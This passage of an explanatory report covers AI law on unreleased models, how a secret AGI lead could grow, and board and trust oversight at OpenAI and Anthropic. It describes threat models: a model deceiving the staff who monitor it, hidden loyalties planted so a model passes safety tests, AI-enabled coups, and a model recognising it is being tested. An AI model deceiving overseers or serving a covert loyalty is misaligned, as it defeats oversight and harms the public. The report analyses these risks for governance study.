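| The model deceives the staff who monitor it, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | A report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A report to the AI Office without undue delay, if the Act covers the model and the incident is serious |
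| A business partner in the EU starts using it | A public transparency report by that day | The model is on the market, and the full duties apply |

The company could lawfully keep the model secret from the public indefinitely, but once it had assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model, it would have to send California a summary, normally within three months. If it made no assessment, it would probably break its own framework, and therefore the law. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect the company, so officials might never notice a missing summary.

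Officials could read an honest summary without learning that the model was AGI. The company has to report on catastrophic risk, and it might conclude that the model poses none. It might also believe that the model would let it take over most of its competitors' business, but that isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage.

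A federal contract could remove even this duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms. If the company agreed with a federal agency to keep the model secret, California might not be entitled to a summary.

The company could avoid European duties more completely. If it used the model only for its own research in California, it could argue strongly that it had not placed the model on the EU market. That argument would be weaker if it had built the secret system by further training a model it already sold in Europe. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the existing duties might also apply to the new version.

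The AI Office might also discover the secret model indirectly. If the company used the model to build a successor and sold that successor in Europe, the company would need technical documentation on how the successor was made. Officials who asked for the documentation might find traces of the secret model, though perhaps long after the company's staff had begun to use it.

From January 2027, the company would also have duties in New York and Illinois if it used or developed the model there. Securities law might require it to tell investors something. An employee responsible for assessing these risks could report certain dangers to the authorities, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

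### The White House Accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It therefore doesn't change what the law would require of the company in the example.

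On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An appointment alone can't require a company to disclose a model, and as of early December, Congress did not appear to have passed a law that does.

Federal policy has opposed the state laws more than it has opposed secrecy. The National Law Review reports that Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. New York still completed its law, and Illinois passed one. On 24 October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the New York law's starting date. A federal statute could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly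 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### An alleged breach

According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

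This dispute shows a weakness in the law. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework, and vague promises make violations harder to catch. The company can also change the framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to be on the public record. A penalty would probably become public, because the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to obtain one. The reports that might lead to such an action are confidential, so the public can't conclude that companies have complied just because it hasn't seen any.

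### Objections to the laws

Companies that operate across the United States complain about having to follow different rules in different states. For example, a company has 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A company can also meet the shortest deadline everywhere, which should not be too hard because so few incidents qualify. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar federal law, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

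The technology trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. It isn't clear whether the latest amendments satisfied TechNet, because some groups may not have had time to respond to them, according to the same analysis. The amendments conceded a lot to companies, including the lower penalty and the confidentiality of internal-use assessments.

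The most important objection to disclosure about unreleased models is confidentiality. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, to evade them. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal work, its competitors might speed up their own. The laws already address much of this by letting companies redact trade secrets and security information from published documents, and by showing the summaries about internal use only to officials. These risks are a good reason to keep the details of a safeguard private, but a weaker reason to keep the public from knowing that a more powerful model exists, because that knowledge would help an attacker much less.

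Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report new test scores for their internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They think this repeated testing would rarely be too burdensome, because large developers already run many of the same tests when they release a model. They concede that disclosure could embarrass a company that gives its models a lot of freedom, but argue that the company would benefit from finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.

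Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission allows companies that don't follow the Code to show that they comply in other ways. Those companies have to explain why their methods are adequate, so refusing to sign may not save them much work.

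## What could one company do with an AGI that no rival has?

A company that can lawfully keep an AGI secret can also use it before any rival has one. People who worry about this expect the company to start by speeding up its own research, which would widen its lead over rivals without anyone outside seeing it. They expect the company, or a few people in it, to eventually turn that lead into wealth and political power. There is some evidence about the early steps of this argument and very little about the last one.

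### Research that speeds itself up

Stix and colleagues think a frontier developer would gain most by automating AI research, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. The developer could run as many copies of an AI system that does research as its chips allowed. A company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions more. These AI researchers would help build a better model, which would then replace them and build an even better one.

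A company with the only AGI would have less reason to sell access to its best model. Sales might be worth less than the research the model could do, and selling access would let competitors study the model. The company would still need money for chips and electricity, but it could earn some by selling access to older models, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do today.

### The arithmetic of a growing lead

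Suppose the leading company starts L months ahead, meaning that its closest follower would need L months to reach the leader's current level. From then on, the leader progresses s times as fast as the follower. After t months the follower has made t months of progress and the leader has made s × t, so the gap is:

L + (s − 1) × t

The answer is in months of the follower's progress. The table shows what happens to a three-month lead.

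| Leader's speed relative to the follower (s) | Gap after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 27 | 51 |

The head start matters much less than the difference in speed. A company that started level with its rival but progressed twice as fast (s = 2) would be 12 months ahead after a year.

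Stix and colleagues consider a similar case, using the efficiency of AI algorithms. They take an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. They then imagine an AI system that raises the yearly improvement to ninefold. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but since 9 is 3 × 3, the company makes two ordinary years' gains in one (s = 2 in the table). With a three-month lead, the leader's algorithms would at first be about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. A year later they would be 3.9 times as efficient, and the leader could train the same model with about a quarter of the computing power.

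These results depend heavily on the follower not improving its methods. If the follower also automates its research and doubles its pace, the gap stops growing and the follower can close it in half the time. The follower can also hire the leader's staff, read the leader's papers and train on the outputs of the leader's released models. A leader that keeps its best model secret cuts off part of this help, so secrecy itself could raise s.

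The table also holds s constant. If each new model were better at research than the last, s would rise and the lead would grow faster than the table shows. Stix and colleagues mention the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. But s could also fall, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run, however many artificial researchers propose them.

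Judging by Anthropic's own figures, s = 2 still seems too high. Mythos Preview fell short of the company's threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of pace, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is evidence against the most dramatic versions of the argument, since Anthropic is one of the companies where a doubling would likely appear first.

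Anthropic's result does not rule out a smaller effect. A company could progress 1.5 times as fast as before without doubling its pace, and if its rivals did not speed up, a three-month lead would grow to nine months within a year. Anthropic also measured only itself, so its result can't be used to estimate the pace at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Why outsiders might not notice

Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress fairly well by using new products and watching companies build data centres. Neither method works well if a company improves its software on the chips it already has and keeps the resulting models to itself. Stix and colleagues caution that if progress accelerates this way, there may be no visible warning.

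Better algorithms could also weaken laws that define frontier models by computing power. If algorithms improved ninefold in a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold in the American state laws. A leading company would more likely use the freed computing power to train an even stronger model, which the laws would still cover, but a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could do so more easily.

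Staff are the most likely source of a leak, as the Axios article showed. Stix and colleagues write that a company might give access to a model to everyone, to selected teams or only to a few leaders, perhaps just the chief executive. If the model did most of the research, restricting access to the smallest group would be more practical, because fewer people would need to know about it.

### From a lead to wealth

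A company with an AGI could make thousands of copies of it and run them day and night. Stix and colleagues think such a company could outcompete firms that rely on people in almost any industry it chose to enter. Regulators might not keep up with its decisions, and unions would have little leverage over an employer that hardly needed workers.

This probably overstates how quickly the company could expand. A drug would still have to go through clinical trials, and a factory would take time to build even if a model designed it well. The company would also have to operate publicly to make money. Competitors would notice a stream of unusually good products, and tax authorities would notice the profits, even if neither knew the cause. Secrecy would therefore hide the research lead better than the wealth it produced. The danger is that by the time anyone identified the source of that wealth, the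 lead could be too large for a rival to close.

### From wealth to political power

A company could gain political power without anyone planning it. Stix and colleagues describe governments that come to depend on one company's systems for intelligence analysis or cyber operations, and officials who increasingly follow the advice of a model they can't examine. The company would then influence decisions that voters expect elected politicians to make.

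Stix and colleagues also imagine a deliberate attempt, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the company's next model to write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. Executives who abuse their power today usually need employees to carry out their orders, and those employees can refuse or keep the emails as evidence. If an AI system did the work instead, there might be no employee to witness it.

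Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways in which advanced AI could remove that need.

A head of state or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person and would not hesitate over an illegal order as a human officer might. A company's leaders could act more covertly because they control how the company trains its models. They could give a model a hidden loyalty to them, so that it passes its safety tests and works normally for a government or army until it has an opportunity to help them take power. Stix and colleagues note that even a rogue employee might be able to do something similar by altering training data or tests, and that the flaw could persist from one generation of models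 to the next.

The remaining route is exclusive access, where a small group might have the only system with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. The group would not need to alter the model's loyalties, since nobody else could use it. A company with a secret AGI would have exclusive access from the day it finished training the model.

xAI provides a minor real example of a company tilting a model towards particular people. In early 2025, reports said that it had instructed its model Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this, according to Stix and colleagues. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each user's request. This is far from a coup, but it shows that changing whom a model favours can be as easy as adding a sentence. Outsiders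 had a chance to notice because Grok was a public product.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company's model runs everything.

The claim that a rich company could go on to control a state remains speculative. The company's data centres are in a country with police, courts and an army. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the American government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose what they can do and put government orders first. He expects a hugely profitable AGI company to be a tempting target for nationalisation. The government might therefore take control of the AGI before the company could use it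 against the government, if officials knew the AGI existed.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. If one company had progressed 1.5 times as fast as its rivals since then and released its models promptly, its rivals would probably not have overtaken it so often. The published record therefore looks much more like a close race than like one company pulling far ahead.

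The seven-week figure is for a single model, however, and a company can replace its own leading model with a better one. In Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI appears to have stayed in front from 11 December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026, with four models in succession. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the score of OpenAI's leading model in February, but OpenAI released a model with a slightly higher score the same day. OpenAI's lead was often tiny, and the company may not have been ahead for all of those six months. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the range of uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide.

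How soon a new ability becomes available to everyone also matters. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so points convert only roughly to months.

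The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. The analysis describes its data as imperfect, and some private testers may have run the open models through services that made them perform worse.

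Chinese developers, who build many of the best open-weight models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If this pattern holds, a company that built an AGI might have it to itself for a few weeks or months, and foreign competitors might need somewhat longer to catch up. That would be enough time to do a great deal of research, but probably not to take over the economy.

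However, these lags come from years when people did most AI research and leading companies usually sold their best models. They might be a poor guide to a company whose AGI did the research and was never sold.

### Leads that published models can't show

A ranking can include a model only after outsiders have been able to test it or the company has published results. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with no overall score.

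There has probably been a hidden lead of this kind before. According to Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee later said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so for six months anyone comparing public chatbots would have missed Anthropic's. OpenAI also kept GPT-4 secret while its staff used it for six months before its release. When the public first tried ChatGPT, OpenAI already had the model that would lead the index for the following year.

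If two companies progress at the same pace, the lead outsiders see is the real lead, minus the leader's delay in releasing models, plus the follower's delay. Suppose one company is nine months ahead but releases its models eight months after finishing them, while its rival waits one month. The leader's products will seem two months ahead. If the leader waits 11 months, its products will seem a month behind, although its internal models are still nine months ahead.

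Some companies may never appear in rankings of released models. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep all its earlier systems internal, including any that people might call AGI. It may be far behind the other developers, but outsiders can't tell from those rankings.

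Published scores are therefore a lower bound on what a company can do. They are still evidence against a very long hidden lead at a company that sells its models, because such a company loses customers by holding back a better product and, in a race this close, would probably lose the top position. But a lead of several months could easily exist without showing up in the index. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published mathematics from models that customers couldn't use, so it is already certain that their unreleased models have had some lead over their products.

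### Several companies or one

Several companies of equal strength could keep any one of them from dominating. If one raised its prices or demanded political favours, a government could turn to another. Bostrom adds that competition would reduce the companies' profits and leave more of the benefit with customers. Rival models could also help check one another for hidden loyalties.

A company in a close race has little time for safety work. One with a nine-month lead could pause for six months to test its model and still be ahead, but one with a seven-week lead would lose its lead. Bostrom thinks this could be a reason to prefer a single AGI developer if the greatest danger is a superintelligent system that doesn't share human goals. He expects competition would be better if AGI turns out to be more like an ordinary technology, and he doesn't choose between the two views.

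A large lead gives a company time to be careful, but it also makes the company more powerful. Outsiders would have to trust the company to use that time for safety, and if the lead were secret, they would not know the company had time to spare.

### A government project

Some people want the American government to build AGI in a national project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. Elected politicians would be in charge, and no company could keep the model from them. But Bostrom doubts that the public would have much control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

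A national project would also combine the AGI with the army, the police and the intelligence agencies. A president would then be well placed to use the openly loyal systems that Davidson and colleagues fear. The project would exclude most of humanity as well, since the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. Other countries might rush to build their own AGI in response.

An international project could include some of those countries. Bostrom considers one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but doubts that it could keep pace with companies or prevent spying by staff from all over the world. Unlike CERN, which doesn't need to hide its physicists' discoveries, an AGI project would have to protect its model weights.

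He also looks at Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to build a satellite network. Members received votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and their use of it. This gave countries a reason to join, but the Soviet Union still set up a rival network with its allies. None of these projects would prevent competition unless governments also agreed to stop it.

### Open global investment

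Bostrom tentatively prefers open global investment, a system in which people and governments around the world can buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The companies would remain private businesses, with stronger internal oversight than usual. The government of the country where they were based would regulate them and promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with a share of the profits and some votes would feel less need to race or sabotage the leader.

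He argues that this would spread ownership more fairly than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and both figures describe extreme inequality. Shares in one AGI company might also be much more concentrated than shares in general.

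Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. In one version of Bostrom's plan, some shares carry one vote and others, which founders could hold, carry 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the total and the rest carried one vote, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely distributed, but he also suggests special voting shares as a way for founders to keep substantial control after a stock market listing.

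Listing on a stock exchange makes it harder for a company to keep secrets, because public companies have to disclose more and their employees have extra protection as whistleblowers. Bostrom puts the cost of compliance at around $100 million a year for a very large company, which an AGI developer could easily afford. He thinks the risk of revealing strategic information to competitors is a more serious deterrent. To make listing more attractive, he suggests waivers from American regulators or a listing in a place such as Bermuda, where the company would have to disclose less. These concessions would remove much of the benefit for anyone worried about a hidden AGI.

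Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made the real situation more like Bostrom's model, but the first buyers did not know about the Riemann proof. Shareholders also can't supervise a model hour by hour. Bostrom admits that if progress became very fast, the outcome would depend increasingly on the values and competence of the few people in charge, and he suggests that government representatives might work inside the company. Any company, listed or not, faces the question of whether a board or trust could restrain those people.

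One version of Bostrom's plan would deliberately create a single leader. The government would subsidise one company, hinder its competitors and let it buy them without antitrust objections. Widespread share ownership might make this monopoly more acceptable, but would not end it. His version with several companies avoids a monopoly and is closer to the situation today, including the race between companies.

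### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The promise was meant to prevent a dangerous race. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

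If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would have one less competitor and more time for safety. The leader would also have OpenAI's help, which might include its researchers and chips, so the promise would reduce the danger of a race by concentrating power. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and safe enough to deserve help. It has never announced that a rival met these conditions.

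It is no longer clear whether the promise is in force. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, set out five principles for OpenAI and did not repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes further than Altman's text, which does not say that the principles replace the charter. In August, OpenAI's website still carried the charter, including the promise.

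Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because companies can collaborate on safety while still competing. He also writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, so if it has dropped the promise, it ought to say so.

Altman's main answer to concentrated power is now to give as many people as possible access to general AI. Earlier that month, according to Euronews, he had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for no one to have the ring. Wide access would help if customers got a system about as good as the company's own, but it would protect them much less if OpenAI kept a far stronger model for itself.

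Even if the charter's promise still stands, it does not limit OpenAI when OpenAI is in the lead. It also cannot take effect if a rival keeps its progress secret, because OpenAI would not know there was a project to assist.

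## Who can overrule the people who run the company?

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders normally choose the directors, but at OpenAI a charitable foundation chooses them, and at Anthropic a trust chooses most of them. Employees can't vote anyone out, but they often know more than the board about what a new model can do, and the company would struggle to build the next one without them. All these people can restrain a chief executive only if they find out in time what he or she is doing.

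### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this made their job harder. A charity then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom had valuable stakes in the company, pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI reinstated Altman five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

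The directors lost because they needed the staff but gave them almost no evidence for the accusation. Employees had little reason to accept an unexplained decision that could wipe out the value of their shares. No court overturned the board's decision, and no shareholder had the votes to reverse it.

### What the directors had not known

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", already sold access to similar models and did not expect it to become so popular. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

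Keach Hagey described a more serious example in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In late 2022 Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three changes to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of the test because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

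Directors of a Delaware company have a legal right to inspect its records for purposes related to their job, so Toner could ask for proof of the three approvals after Altman mentioned them. But directors can't ask for records of something they don't know about, such as a test in India.

Rumours also linked the dismissal to a secret breakthrough. Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that several researchers had warned the board by letter about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at primary-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman later called the reports an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed. In 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had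 renamed the project Strawberry, and OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, that September. o1 was much better at mathematics than earlier models, so Q* was probably a real advance, but no public evidence links it to the dismissal.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

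The summary is good evidence against the claim that the directors panicked after seeing a dangerous model. It is much weaker evidence that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, because directors can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals.

### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, its charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group. Although the foundation is a minority shareholder, it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

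State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop its restructuring. They allowed it on conditions instead. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not shareholders' profits. The company must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance. California obtained similar promises and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

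Under another condition, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own criteria. Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 but left that September. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is on the foundation's board but can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

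Formally, this committee is a stronger check than any OpenAI had in 2023, because it can stop a release without having to dismiss the chief executive. Its power over a model that the company intends to keep for itself is less clear. Blocking a release would not affect such a model, but the committee oversees safety practices generally, so it could presumably demand limits on internal use.

The foundation is also less independent of the company than its powers suggest. When the new structure began, nearly all the same people sat on both boards. Foundation directors voting on whether to dismiss the company's directors would mostly have been voting on themselves and their colleagues.

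The committee's performance is hard to judge. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the committee may have ordered the move, agreed to it or only heard about it.

### Anthropic's trust

When OpenAI dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. This presumably reassured people who feared losing their investment, but it was less reassuring to anyone worried that nobody could remove a bad chief executive.

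Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to install directors willing to do it.

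Anthropic said in 2023 that it must notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Finishing a model that could do most of the company's research might count as such an action, but this is unclear from the description. The trust has chosen directors but is not publicly known to have removed one or stopped the company from training or using a model.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of shares.

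| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
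| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A small number of special matters |

Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains. Any four of them can therefore cast 50.1% of the general votes. The seven together own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and their holdings are nearly equal, so those four would own about 6%. This arrangement spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, the owner of xAI, whose listing left Elon Musk in control.

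The trust still appears to have final authority, because it chooses most of the board. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If thezvi is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only while much of the staff supports the trustees, and OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board in November 2023.

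An employee's votes in Class E depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. These employees might care less about the share price than OpenAI's employees did. But they would still be choosing between trustees they had probably never met and founders they worked for.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Class F and Class E disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. These provisions might matter a great deal in 2040, but they would not help if the founders misused a powerful model next year.

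The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, which is an advantage, but they did not make their careers in AI research, so they probably depend on the company's staff to explain what a new model can do.

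### What ordinary shareholders can do

Public investors can't outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. They can sell their shares and, in some circumstances, sue.

Anthropic's stock exchange listing made it easier for shareholders to sue its directors. Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit with a public purpose. To sue them for failing to do so, shareholders need 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, but only $2 million worth if it is listed. At the sale price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost $22 billion. At the same price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a small group of investors could afford.

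Delaware law does not give this right to the people the public purpose is supposed to benefit. Someone who feared harm from an unreleased Claude model would have to become a fairly rich shareholder before they could sue over the company's mission. Even then, the directors would have wide discretion in balancing the interests, and the shareholder would need some evidence of what the directors had done in private.

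Large business partners can put pressure on the company even when they have no votes. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it could offer jobs to the whole staff. Anthropic plans to buy $111 billion of computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, and each owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. Both would have good reason to object if the trust did something that threatened the business.

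### What the prospectus revealed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it promotes the shares to investors. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and started its road show on 10 November, when it set its first price range. It therefore kept the document confidential for 147 days after the announcement, about as long as the rule allowed, although reporters saw a leaked copy in September.

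In Anthropic's IPO filing, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list is unusual because it includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that Claude could pass its flaws on to later models it helps to build, and that people might find such flaws hard to detect.

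Some of the warnings apply directly to unreleased models. Anthropic wrote that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which the company may not discover until a released model has caused a serious incident. It added that a model may realise it is being tested, which makes the results harder to trust (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). An investor could not learn from these candid admissions how capable the company's best internal model was.

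Anthropic came closest to discussing AGI when it wrote about AI that speeds up AI research. On 2 November it added that its internal evaluations and projections for future models suggested it might soon reach the threshold its safety framework sets for dramatically faster progress, though it said no current model had crossed it. It also admitted that it had failed to anticipate significant accelerations in its own pace and might fail again, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026), a Romanian article based on a TechCrunch report.

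Eight days later, Anthropic changed its position and, in the version of 10 November, treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relays a Gizmodo report. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research pace in September, but its policy also applies if staff *expect* one. Playtech therefore presents the change as a reassessment of what future models might do, not as evidence of a new discovery.

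The public learned this important news about research inside the company from a document meant for prospective investors. In this case, selling shares made Anthropic more open with the public than California's law did, because under that law reports on internal use go only to state officials.

### What investors are entitled to know

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its business, finances, management and main risks in a prospectus. It is liable if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important or is misleading because it omits a fact. Afterwards, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events within four business days.

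The courts call a fact "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company does not have to announce every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a company does not break the main rule against securities fraud by staying silent, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading.

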